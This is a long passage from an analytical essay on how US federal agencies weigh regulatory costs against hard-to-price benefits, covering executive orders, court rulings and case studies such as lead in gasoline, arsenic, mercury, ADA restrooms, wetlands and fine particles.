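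The burden of production stayed about as heavy. Agencies had to quantify costs and benefits "to the extent feasible" and compare their plan with the alternatives. Clinton described qualitative measures as "essential to consider" and included among the benefits agencies should assess the reduction of discrimination, which would cover much of the entrance rule's purpose.

President Obama's Executive Order 13563, printed in the Federal Register (2011), was the first of these orders to mention human dignity. It kept Clinton's "justify" test. Each agency "is directed" to quantify benefits and costs as accurately as possible, but "may consider" equity, human dignity, fairness and other values that are hard to measure, and may describe them in words.

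So an agency that skips a cost estimate disobeys the president, while discussing dignity is optional. Obama's order gave advocates language they could quote to a hostile reviewer, but it changed neither burden and added no duty to discuss dignity beyond Clinton's general instruction to consider what is hard to measure.

### What counts as an adequate estimate

OMB's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to do the analysis that Clinton's order requires, so it mainly affects the burden of production. An agency that follows the circular has usually produced enough for OIRA, and a reviewer can send back an analysis that doesn't follow it. OMB replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, after public comment and outside peer review.

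The 2023 version lowered the discount rate and allowed agencies to give more weight to gains for poorer people. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that it also kept a recommendation to take a global point of view. The global view matters most for climate rules, because most of the people who benefit from lower American emissions live abroad. An analyst who counts only domestic gains will find a much smaller benefit from the same cut in emissions.

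The 2023 version had little time to affect rules. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. Weeks later, in Executive Order 14192, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* still cites the discount rates from the 2003 text, and OMB does not appear to have issued a new version since.

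### Who loses when a number is missing

Because nobody can enforce the orders in court, a challenger must find a duty elsewhere, usually in the statute behind the rule or in the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions. The results have depended heavily on a few words in each statute.

The Supreme Court decided the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, in 1980, before Reagan's order. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. It had little evidence about harm at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that carcinogens have no safe level and to require the lowest exposure that industry could achieve.

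The Court set the limit aside. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. OSHA's precautionary policy had left employers to bear the uncertainty. Under Stevens's test, the agency had to produce evidence about the size of the risk and would lose if that evidence fell short. He added that OSHA did not need mathematical precision and could use cautious assumptions. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

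A year later, textile companies argued that OSHA also had to show that the health gains from its new limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, bore a reasonable relationship to the cost. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Court rejected the argument. The statute required OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". The majority read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and concluded that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and put workers' health first.

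OSHA therefore still had to produce evidence of a significant risk and of what the industry could manage, but it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. The decision came four months after Reagan's order. Because the order applied only "to the extent permitted by law", Reagan could not use it to impose the "outweigh" test on these standards.

EPA had a much less helpful statute when it tried to ban nearly all products containing asbestos. The Toxic Substances Control Act required it to choose the least burdensome way of dealing with an unreasonable risk. After ten years of work, EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing but not calculated the costs and benefits of the options in between. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the ban.

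The judges also objected to how EPA used unquantified benefits. The agency had counted deaths prevented over 13 years, then cited the lives the ban would save later as a further reason for it. The court held that unquantified benefits could do no more than "tip the balance in close cases." By EPA's own figures, some products were far from close cases. Banning asbestos shingles, for example, would have cost at least $72 million for each death prevented.

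It is hard to say whether the entrance rule would pass that test. A shortfall of $11 million on a cost of $50 million might be close, but the court gave no threshold. To show that the case was close, an agency would also have to say how much access is worth, and it doesn't have that figure. In 2016 Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement from the statute, and with it part of the burden of production that had defeated EPA.

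In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), trucking companies argued that EPA should have considered cost when it set national limits for ozone and fine particles. The Supreme Court unanimously held that EPA could not consider cost, because the Clean Air Act tells the agency to set limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. EPA could not have used even a perfect estimate of the industry's expenses to set these limits.

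Judges have been much stricter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC was outside OIRA's review until 2025 because it is an independent agency, but its statutes require it to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. In 2010 it adopted a rule that let shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of a company for three years put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The rule's main benefit, a board that answers to its shareholders, is hard to value in dollars. Its costs were easier to estimate because companies had spent money fighting rival candidates in earlier elections.

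The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The judges wrote that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits" of the rule, and had neither estimated what companies would spend nor explained why it couldn't. This is a burden of production, which means an agency must give a number or a good reason for not having one. In practice this burden may also decide the outcome, since an agency that loses on this ground has to start again, and the SEC chose not to appeal.

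In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed EPA's complete refusal to consider cost when deciding whether to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act told EPA to regulate these emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. In the impact analysis that Clinton's order required, EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the quantifiable benefits of cutting the toxic emissions would be only $4 million to $6 million a year. The equipment used to cut those emissions would also reduce fine particles, which brought the estimated total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

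The Court held, five to four, that EPA had acted unreasonably and had to consider cost, since a rule that does "significantly more harm than good" is not appropriate. But Scalia, by now a justice, wrote for the majority that EPA could decide how to consider cost, and did not have to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage in a formal analysis. He left open whether EPA could count the benefits of reducing particles.

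Graham and Noe think agencies must now weigh costs against benefits unless a statute forbids it. They rely partly on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court cited *Michigan* and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Their conclusion seems to go beyond the holding in *Michigan*, since an agency can consider cost without comparing total costs with total benefits. But several lower courts have moved toward their view. In 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated a wildlife rule because the Fish and Wildlife Service had not weighed the rule's costs and benefits. In 2026 another Texas court struck down a merger-reporting rule that had tripled companies' costs, partly because the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to those costs.

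A value can also prevail in these courts without a dollar figure. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit struck down a rule that required charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry tracking devices. The judges found that the rule's "insignificant benefits" bore no rational relationship to its "serious financial and privacy costs". Nobody had to estimate what the captains' privacy was worth in dollars. The captains had the advantage of being the challengers, so they only had to convince the court that the government had given their privacy too little weight. Disabled people defending an entrance rule would instead depend on the agency to make the case for their dignity in its own record.

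In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Administrative Procedure Act creates no general duty for agencies to carry out or commission their own studies. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and stations one company can own in a local market. Opponents said this would reduce ownership by women and minorities. The commission had asked for evidence on this, found nothing persuasive and concluded that harm was unlikely. A lower court wanted better data, but the Supreme Court sided with the commission.

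In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the SEC lost when it tried to rely on a lack of data. Its rule required companies to disclose more about why and when they bought back their own shares, and the agency said it couldn't quantify most of the effects. Business groups had suggested data and methods in their comments. The Fifth Circuit held that the SEC had not dealt with these suggestions and had not shown that the effects were impossible to quantify. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the analysis. The SEC missed the deadline, and the court vacated the rule.

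The two rulings are compatible. An agency doesn't have to look for numbers, but it has to respond when someone offers a way to get them. Outsiders therefore share the burden of production, which favors those who can afford an economist. If building owners submitted a survey of what wheelchair users would pay to use the front door, the agency would have to use it or explain what was wrong with it. The agency could criticize the sample, but it would be harder to argue, as the Yavapai did about their land, that the question itself is mistaken when a court has asked for an estimate.

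### A budget that counts only costs

In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025). For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from those repeals must cover the new regulation's costs. The total net cost of the regulations and repeals that all agencies finalized in fiscal 2025 had to be "significantly less than zero", and from 2026 OMB gives each agency a yearly cost allowance.

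Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of OIRA, explains in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) that when agencies repeal a rule, they can count as savings only the effects that agencies have traditionally listed as costs. His example is a safety rule that lowers medical bills. If the agency recorded the lower bills as a benefit when it made the rule, it should not subtract the higher bills from the savings when it repeals the rule.

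The table compares this budget with the weighing of costs and benefits that Clinton's order requires. It values each death prevented at $13 million, as in the entrance example, and all amounts are for one year.

| Action | What the agency weighs under Clinton's order | What the 2025 budget records |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the entrance rule | $50 million cost, $39 million benefit, access for 2 million people | $50 million cost |
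| Repeal the entrance rule before owners do the work | $50 million saved, $39 million benefit lost, access lost | $50 million saving |
| Repeal another rule that costs $50 million and prevents 30 deaths | $50 million saved, $390 million benefit lost | $50 million saving |

An agency could therefore offset the cost of the entrance rule by repealing the rule that prevents 30 deaths. The budget would balance, but the public would be $351 million a year worse off, not counting the value of access. Weighing costs against benefits is supposed to prevent this. Clark insists that Clinton's order remains in force and that agencies must still consider the benefits of everything they issue or repeal. Formally, a new rule has to pass the old cost-benefit test and also fit the budget.

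The case for a cost-only budget resembles the case for any spending limit. Agencies impose costs on other people, and the total can keep growing even when each rule looks worthwhile alone. A ceiling makes officials set priorities. But this budget does not record the benefits lost when a rule is cut, so an agency that needs savings has reason to choose rules to cut that have large costs, however large their benefits. Fraas and colleagues conclude that the requirement effectively replaces a comparison of benefits and costs for new rules with a comparison of costs and savings.

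The budget also affects rules that Congress requires agencies to set without considering cost, such as EPA's air-quality limits. Under Clark's guidance, EPA would still generally have to offset the cost of such a limit by repealing rules issued under other statutes.

The definitions make the ten-for-one target easier to reach than it sounds. A new rule counts only if OIRA considers it significant and it imposes costs. Repeals of any size count, and so does shortening a form. In fiscal 2025, agencies finalized about 129 deregulatory actions for each regulatory one (646 and 5), with net savings of about $211.8 billion, according to Owens (2026) in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity.

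OIRA does keep agencies from offsetting a yearly cost with a one-off saving of the same size. Its accounting treats rules as permanent and converts one-off savings into a yearly equivalent at 7 percent, so a single saving of $200 million counts as only $14 million a year. An agency would need a one-off saving of about $714 million to offset the entrance rule.

The administration's 2026 plan is much bigger. It targets 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings, according to Revell (2026), *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. If agencies calculate these savings by the same method, the total counts only what businesses and others would no longer have to spend, so it doesn't show whether the country would be better off. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026), environmental law professor Daniel Farber calls EPA's claims of huge savings from its repeals "a house of cards".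 In *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), he argues that agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are withdrawing.

### Making a rule and repealing one

Reagan's order was fairly even-handed on this point. Agencies had to analyze existing major rules as well as new ones, and write an impact analysis for any major rule they suspended. Obama asked agencies to review old rules, expand the good ones and repeal the bad ones.

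In February 2025 Trump told agencies to list rules for repeal or change in seven categories. Most of the categories concern legal authority or particular policy goals, and only one compares a rule's costs with its public benefits. In April, according to Notice & Comment, a blog run by the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, he told agencies to test their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions and repeal any that were "facially unlawful". They were to do so under the "good cause" exemption, which lets an agency skip public comment.

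OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo that Clark sent in October 2025, sets a fairly low standard for treating a rule as "unlawful". The agency should be convinced that the rule is illegal and have a reasonably good chance of winning in court. If so, it doesn't matter that the rule was good policy when the agency adopted it. OIRA limits its review of such a repeal to 14 days, down from the normal maximum of 90.

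Fraas and colleagues write that the memo drops the requirement for economic analysis, though it still urges agencies to carry out a cost-benefit analysis even for these repeals, as a defence against lawsuits, and leaves them to decide whether the delay is worth it. For other repeals, agencies should quantify wherever they can, and the memo cites *Michigan* as a reason. The policy scholar Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, thinks that formally letting agencies ignore analysis may end a norm that has lasted for decades, according to a summary from Rutgers, his university.

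The legal argument for skipping the cost-benefit analysis is coherent. If Congress never authorized a rule, the agency can't keep it, however many lives it saves. But the agency decides that the rule is unlawful without taking comments from people who might show that the decision is wrong. The burden of production almost disappears, since the agency has to give only a brief statement of its legal reasons. Those who want to keep the rule have to go to court after the agency has repealed it.

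OIRA also tells agencies to count benefits of deregulation that have no dollar value. Its main example is the freedom of people and firms to run their own affairs, which an agency may describe in words where it can't quantify it. The memo accepts a purely qualitative analysis for subjects that involve only dignity, such as the use of the American flag on wine labels. Obama's order allowed the same kind of argument for equity and human dignity. The memo doesn't suggest that agencies describe the dignity people might lose when a rule is repealed.

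Supporters of treating repeals differently from new rules say that a repeal restores freedom, and that the government should have to justify interfering with people but not stopping. OIRA adds that agencies must forecast a rule's effects when they make it, but by the time of a repeal can look at what happened. Hindsight does give agencies better data, but that is a reason to do the analysis. The argument from freedom depends on the baseline. Once main entrances are level, wheelchair users will go in at the front unless the government acts again. Repeal is then the change from the baseline, and some people would lose by it.

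The courts give less support to treating repeals differently from new rules. When the Reagan administration withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency needs a reasoned analysis to revoke a rule. OIRA concedes in its memo that the arbitrary-and-capricious test applies to repeals too. But *Prometheus* shows how the same test can favour a repeal in practice. If nobody has good data on what people will lose, an agency that asked for evidence and received none can go ahead with the repeal.

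### Writing the analysis into statute

A president can change an executive order quickly, and Congress has never passed a general law that makes agencies maximize net benefits. In March 2026, Senators Deb Fischer and James Lankford introduced S. 4151, which would require agencies to do so for major rules. The bill would also cover independent agencies, except on monetary policy, and let people harmed by a rule sue over a missing or inadequate analysis. Both burdens would become law, and judges would enforce them.

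The bill would let an agency pass over the option with the highest net benefits to account for effects it can't quantify, including effects on civil rights. The agency would have to list all of those effects, explain why they justify the choice, and get approval from the head of OIRA, a White House official. These requirements would apply to an entrance rule if it were large enough to count as major.

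Under the bill, the agency could also consider only costs and benefits "within the scope of the statutory provision" that authorizes the rule. A strict reading might exclude side benefits, such as the drop in fine particles in *Michigan*. The benefits counted for that rule could then fall from at least $37 billion a year to at most $6 million, against the same $9.6 billion cost. Repealing a major rule also takes a rule, so the bill would probably require the same analysis for the repeal, which would remove some of the imbalance that the 2025 orders created.

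### What happens before publication

Clinton's order requires disclosure of part of the bargaining. After publication, an agency must identify the substantive changes between the draft it sent to OIRA and the version it issued, including which ones OIRA suggested. OIRA must release the documents the two exchanged during the review and keep a public log of its contacts with outsiders.

These duties cover the formal review, which begins when the agency submits a draft. In its October 2025 memo, OIRA encourages agencies to preview and develop their repeals with it before that point. These conversations don't have to appear in the published exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* calls the impact analysis one of several inputs to a decision, alongside the statute and the administration's political priorities. The reasons given in a final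 rule may not be the ones that decided the matter.

We can learn least from the orders and judgments about rules that agencies never proposed. If officials dropped the entrance rule at an early meeting because its main benefit would appear as a blank, there would be no published draft, impact analysis or lawsuit, and only the people at the meeting could say why.

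## Rules in which values were counted, priced or left out

A published major rule usually comes with hundreds of pages in which a reader can check which gains officials priced, which they only described, and whether they went ahead anyway. Seven such rules, and a decision EPA made in 2026 about air pollution, show several ways a value can be left out of the total. They can't show how often this happens, because lawyers and economists write about the rules they find striking, and several of the accounts below come from critics of cost-benefit analysis.

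### Lead in gasoline

Refiners used to add lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. EPA began to limit it in the 1970s on a precautionary argument. The agency had good reason to think lead from exhaust was harming children, but it couldn't say how many or how badly. A federal appeals court accepted the argument in 1976, holding that EPA could act on a significant risk without proving that harm had already happened. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, the Reagan White House announced a review of the limits in August 1981, and all sides expected it to loosen them. EPA instead tightened them in October 1982.

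In March 1985 EPA went much further and cut the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.10. By then it had better evidence from a national health survey, which had drawn blood from thousands of people in the late 1970s, while the early limits were taking effect. Lead in blood had fallen along with lead in gasoline. EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues used that relationship to predict the effects of a deeper cut in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985).

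EPA's economists estimated that the cut in lead in gasoline would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. About $5.9 billion of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, which would mean fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The link between lead and blood pressure was new, and EPA was still asking for more information about it when it announced the limit. The economists therefore also calculated the benefits without the effects on blood pressure, and these still exceeded the costs by $1.3 billion.

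Most of the remaining benefits were unrelated to health. Lead fouls spark plugs and corrodes exhaust systems, so car owners would save $914 million on maintenance, more than the rule's total cost. The economists valued the benefit to children at $600 million. They counted 172,000 children whose blood lead would fall below the level that doctors then treated as dangerous, and allowed about $3,500 each for medical care and extra schooling. They put no price on a child's lost intelligence, a family's distress, or harm to children whose blood lead was already below that level.

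These gaps did not matter, because the priced benefits were so large. When EPA reviewed 15 of its early impact analyses, it credited the lead analysis with the largest gain, $6.7 billion in net benefits, from recommending a much stricter standard. The case fits Sunstein, Revesz and Livermore's argument for using numbers, since economists inside a deregulatory administration won a tougher rule. But the survey could show the effect of cutting lead only because EPA had already cut some on a precautionary argument. If officials in the early 1970s had needed to show a positive net benefit before acting, they would not have had the data to do so.

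### Arsenic and the cancers nobody priced

Arsenic occurs naturally in some groundwater, and the old limit for drinking water was 50 parts per billion. The Safe Drinking Water Act generally requires EPA to set the limit as close as feasible to a level that harms nobody, which for arsenic is zero. EPA judged that water systems could feasibly reach 3 parts per billion. But a 1996 amendment lets the agency choose a looser limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify its costs, so the estimates of benefits and costs could decide the arsenic limit.

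The table gives EPA's estimates from January 2001, in millions of dollars a year, with costs at a 3 percent discount rate.

| Limit (parts per billion) | Cost | Priced benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $698 | $214 to $491 |
| 5 | $415 | $191 to $356 |
| 10 | $180 | $140 to $198 |
| 20 | $67 | $66 to $75 |

In 2000 the agency had proposed a limit of 5. Of the four limits, it chose 10, the strictest at which costs fell within the range of priced benefits.

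Those benefits covered only bladder and lung cancer. EPA multiplied the deaths it expected to prevent, 21 to 30 a year at the limit of 10, by the value of a statistical life. It had no good estimate of what people would pay to avoid a nonfatal cancer, so it used one for chronic bronchitis, about $607,000 a case. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, cites Sunstein's finding that EPA left five of the seven cancers linked to arsenic unquantified. The agency also had no estimate for damage to the heart, lungs, nerves, and immune and hormone systems.

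The omission matters most in the choice between limits of 5 and 10. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 would have cost an extra $234 million a year and added $52 million to $158 million in priced benefits. If avoiding the other five cancers and the other illnesses was worth at least the remaining $76 million to $183 million a year, the stricter limit would have been the better choice. EPA listed these missing effects but could not tell whether they were worth that much.

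Unlike the lead analysis, this one led to a weaker rule than the older argument would have, since feasibility alone would have set the limit at 3. The limit still fell by four-fifths, so it's hard to call the result a defeat for health. The incoming Bush administration suspended the new limit in 2001, then kept it after a National Academy of Sciences panel found the cancer risks higher than EPA had assumed.

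### Fish with no market

Power plants draw in huge volumes of river and sea water for cooling, which kills fish, eggs and larvae. The Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available" for minimizing the damage. Environmental groups argued that this meant closed-cycle cooling, which reuses the water and can cut the deaths by up to 98 percent. In 2004 EPA instead adopted cheaper measures for the largest existing plants, which it estimated would cost $389 million a year, compared with $3.5 billion for closed-cycle cooling.

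EPA could price the fish that people catch, because they are sold commercially or anglers spend money to catch them. But most of the organisms the plants kill are small species that nobody fishes for, or young that die before anyone could catch them. EPA priced about 2 percent of the fish and put the benefits at $83 million a year. In his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), Justice Stevens pointed out that EPA had estimated $735 million when it tried to value all the aquatic life. The rule looks worth its cost only with the higher estimate.

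EPA also let a plant apply for a looser standard if its costs were significantly greater than the benefits at its site. A plant's lawyers could then compare all of the plant's costs with the value of a small fraction of the fish. The majority held that the statute allowed EPA to compare costs and benefits in this way.

When it rewrote the rule, EPA surveyed households about what they would pay to protect fish in general. Revesz and Livermore recommend surveys of this kind, but EPA left the results out of its total when it issued the final rule in 2014. The priced benefits were $33 million a year, against costs of at least $275 million. The agency issued the rule anyway, saying that the benefits justified the costs once it took the unpriced benefits into account. Clinton's softer wording, "justify" instead of "outweigh", helped EPA defend its decision, although the rule still did not require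 closed-cycle cooling at existing plants.

### Mercury and the particles that paid for it

Coal-burning power plants release mercury, which settles in water, builds up in fish and can damage the brains of children whose mothers eat the fish while pregnant. EPA's 2011 limits on these emissions led to *Michigan v. EPA*. The agency had priced the benefits of reducing mercury at no more than $6 million a year, against annual costs of $9.6 billion.

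The low figure comes from what EPA tried to price. It looked at about 240,000 children a year whose families eat fish they catch for recreation in American fresh waters. The rule would raise these children's IQ by an average of 0.002 points, or about 511 points in total. EPA valued each point at roughly $8,000 to $12,000 in lifetime earnings.

Sinden points out that this excluded most exposure, because pregnant women who eat fish usually buy it from a shop, and much of that fish comes from foreign waters. It also left out possible damage to the heart and immune system, all harm to wildlife, and every other toxic pollutant that the rule covered. The $6 million figure measures the future pay of one small group of children, but a reader who saw it alone might conclude that mercury is nearly harmless.

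The rule's priced benefits exceeded its costs because it would also reduce fine particles. The equipment that captures mercury and acid gases also captures the sulfur dioxide that forms these particles, and EPA estimated that the rule would prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year. The drop in particles accounted for nearly all of the priced benefits. Economists call such side effects co-benefits, and critics have objected to counting them ever since.

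The critics' argument is mostly about legal authority. Congress addressed fine particles in separate provisions, which require EPA to set a safe level and leave the states to plan how to reach it. The critics say that if the agency can justify any rule by the particles it happens to remove, a law about mercury becomes a way of regulating particles without following those provisions. Some also suspect double counting, since states may have to make the same cuts anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, but a careful baseline avoids double counting by leaving out any cuts that would happen without the rule.

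Economists reply that preventing a death is the same gain whichever section of the law led to it. Resources for the Future points out that OMB's guidance tells agencies to include important side effects, and that counting them can also weaken the case for a rule. In 2010, for example, EPA counted the extra carbon dioxide from the electricity that cement plants would use to run their pollution controls. If an agency left out the good side effects, it would have to leave out bad ones like this too.

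Both sides can be partly right because they are answering different questions. One is the legal question of whether Congress allowed EPA to regulate, and the Supreme Court left the role of co-benefits open in *Michigan v. EPA*. The other is whether people would be better off with the rule, which depends on all its effects. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA compared only the mercury benefits with the costs and withdrew its finding that regulation was appropriate, but left the limits in force. The Biden administration restored the finding and tightened the limits in 2024. In early 2026, EPA repealed the 2024 changes and kept the older standards.

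The benefits of reducing particles helped justify other rules too. By the time of the first Trump administration, they had accounted for more than half of the benefits that executive agencies calculated for their rules over a decade, according to LPE Project's *Losing at its own game*. The American Prospect reports that EPA has no dollar estimate for most of the pollutants it regulates under the Clean Air Act. As long as particle benefits were large enough to justify a rule, EPA had little need to price the harm the rule was meant to address. Its mercury estimate could stay at $6 million without putting the mercury rule at risk.

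### Toilets, prisons and the break-even point

In 2010 the Justice Department revised its design standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department valued the changes mainly by the time they would save disabled people, and it put the net benefits of the standards as a whole at $9.3 billion, using a 7 percent discount rate. But some individual requirements had costs greater than their measured benefits, including one for more clear floor space beside the toilet in single-user restrooms, so that someone in a wheelchair could pull alongside and slide across.

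Without that space, many wheelchair users need another person's help to use the toilet, and a few minutes saved is a very poor measure of what they gain. The department therefore did separate break-even analyses for two kinds of room. Where the door opens outward, costs exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year, and the department expected 677 million uses a year. To cover the gap, users would have to value the extra safety, independence and privacy at just under 5 cents a visit. Where the door opens inward, the gap was about $19 million a year, but the department expected only 8.7 million uses, so users would have to value these benefits at about $2.20 a visit. The department judged that the benefits were very likely worth more than that, and kept both requirements.

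In 2012 the department used the method the other way round. In the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003, Congress had told the attorney general to issue national standards that would not substantially increase prison spending. The older argument, which required no number, was the Supreme Court's 1994 holding that violent assault is not part of the punishment for a crime, and that prison officials who knowingly disregard the risk of it violate the Constitution.

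The Justice Department estimated that more than 209,000 people had been victims of sexual abuse in American prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. It sorted the abuse by severity and put a dollar value on avoiding each kind. For an adult, avoiding the worst kind was worth about $310,000 based on what people would pay to prevent such crimes, or $480,000 based on what juries award to victims. For a child in custody, the figure was about $675,000. Nobody knew how much abuse the standards would prevent, so the analysts calculated how much they would have to prevent for the benefits to equal the costs. Full compliance would cost about $470 million a year, and the standards would break even if they spared about 1,670 people a year, less than 1 percent of the victims.

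Lisa Heinzerling, a Georgetown law professor who had run EPA's policy office, attacked the Justice Department's cost-benefit analysis of its prison rape standards in a 2012 essay, *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark*. She argued that rape is a crime because the victim did not consent, so it makes no sense to ask what price would make up for it. She also objected that Congress had never asked for this comparison. Congress had limited how much the standards could add to prison budgets, which the department could have checked without pricing any assault.

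Sunstein, who ran OIRA when it reviewed both rules, has defended break-even analysis for cases like these, where an agency knows a benefit is real but cannot measure it. Unlike a plain total, the method let the Justice Department describe in words what it means to need help on the toilet. The department could also issue a requirement whose priced benefits fell short of its costs, without inventing a dollar value for dignity.

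But the method also changed the claim. The department still had to show that the gain was worth the money, whereas under an argument from rights, a business that wanted to keep the old layout would have had to show why it should be excused. A wheelchair user who can't reach the toilet is in the same position whichever way the door opens, yet her case looks about 45 times stronger in one kind of room than in the other because more people use that kind. If the inward-opening rooms had been a hundred times rarer at the same cost, the figure would have been $220 a visit, and a sceptical reviewer might well have said no.

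In the prison case, the break-even threshold was so low that nobody could seriously have expected the standards to miss it. The calculation therefore looks harmless, but also unnecessary. If the threshold had been 60 percent of victims, the department would have had to choose between following the calculation and upholding the principle that the state must protect people it locks up. The standards came out almost two years after their statutory deadline of June 2010, though it is hard to say how much the economic analysis contributed to the delay.

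### Wetlands: a benefit that went back to being unquantified

In most of these cases, officials had never managed to price the missing benefit, although EPA once tried to value all the aquatic life that power plants kill. An agency can also declare a benefit unquantifiable after counting it in the total for a final rule.

In 2015 the Obama administration issued a rule that defined which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers estimated that the rule would produce benefits of $339 million to $572 million a year and cost $158 million to $465 million a year. Most of the estimated benefits came from the value people put on wetlands, which the agencies based on older surveys of what households would pay to preserve them.

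In 2017 the Trump administration proposed to repeal the rule and published a new analysis that moved the value of wetlands to the list of unquantified benefits. Sinden reports that the estimated benefits fell by 85 to 90 percent. That would leave at most about $86 million a year, well below the lowest estimate of the costs, so the rule now failed the cost-benefit test it had passed before, though neither the rule nor the wetlands had changed.

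The agencies said that the surveys were old and that people's attitudes might have changed since. This was a fair point about the data, since some of the studies dated from the 1980s, but the agencies also relied on old studies for the costs and kept those in dollars. In *Science* that year, the economists Kevin Boyle, Matthew Kotchen and Kerry Smith found no consistent basis for dropping the largest category of benefits. An analyst can replace an outdated survey with a new one or widen the range around the old result. By leaving the entry blank, the agencies in practice valued wetlands at zero in the total. They completed the repeal in 2019.

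### Fine particles lose their price

In January 2026, EPA applied the same treatment to fine particles and ozone, whose reduction had supported many of its other rules. EPA (2026) gave four main reasons in the economic analysis of a rule for new gas turbines used to generate power.

EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" because it published single figures where the science supported only a range. The effect of each further cut also becomes less certain as the air gets cleaner. For smaller rules, EPA had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton released upwind of a city does far more harm than a ton released over empty land. It also questioned whether to count any gains in places that already meet its air-quality standards. Finally, it noted that reductions in particles and ozone had accounted for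 most of the priced benefits of many rules about other pollutants, a long-standing complaint about co-benefits.

The objection to the benefit-per-ton method is the strongest of these, especially for a small rule whose sources are in only a few places. A sensible response would be to model those places properly or to publish a wider range. Resources for the Future replies that EPA has published ranges for decades. The agency's software routinely produces them for both deaths and dollars, and for particles EPA has often given two estimates from different studies and warned against averaging them.

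The researchers at Resources for the Future also reject the idea that pollution does no harm below the level set by clean-air standards. EPA sets a standard partly by judging how much margin of safety is adequate. When it tightened the particle standard in 2024, it said that studies continued to support a linear relationship with no threshold, meaning that each further cut prevents some deaths even where the air already meets the standard. EPA also acknowledged that the evidence is thinner at very low concentrations. Past analyses showed how much of the benefit arose at each level of pollution, so readers could discount the doubtful part.

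EPA was less cautious about costs. It lacked data on what basic controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a more elaborate technology, noted that the result was probably too high, and published the dollar figure. It counted the controls' running costs only until 2032 but counted fuel savings from more efficient turbines over their full 30-year lives. On this basis, it estimated that the rule would save turbine owners a total of $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate.

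For health, EPA described asthma, heart disease and early death in words, and gave numbers only for emissions. It estimated that by 2032 the rule would cut nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and particles, by 15 to 296 tons a year. The agency said it would continue to quantify emissions, but it did not estimate how many people would die or fall ill. The turbine analysis therefore lacks a count of deaths as well as a dollar value for them, so readers cannot divide the cost by the number of deaths to do a break-even analysis, as the Justice Department could for restrooms because it had counted the visits.

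EPA expected only about three turbines a year to face extra costs under this rule, so a full estimate might not have changed much. But the final version cuts emissions significantly less than the Biden administration's proposal would have, according to Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups have petitioned EPA to reconsider and strengthen the rule.

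EPA says it will return to dollar values once its models meet rigorous standards, but it has given no date, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, doubts the change will alter any rule. He says the agency has mostly used its benefit figures in recent years to win public support, so the new policy mainly takes an argument away from its critics. Bryan Hubbell of Resources for the Future, who worked at EPA for 27 years, thinks the figures also help the agency decide the general direction of its policies.

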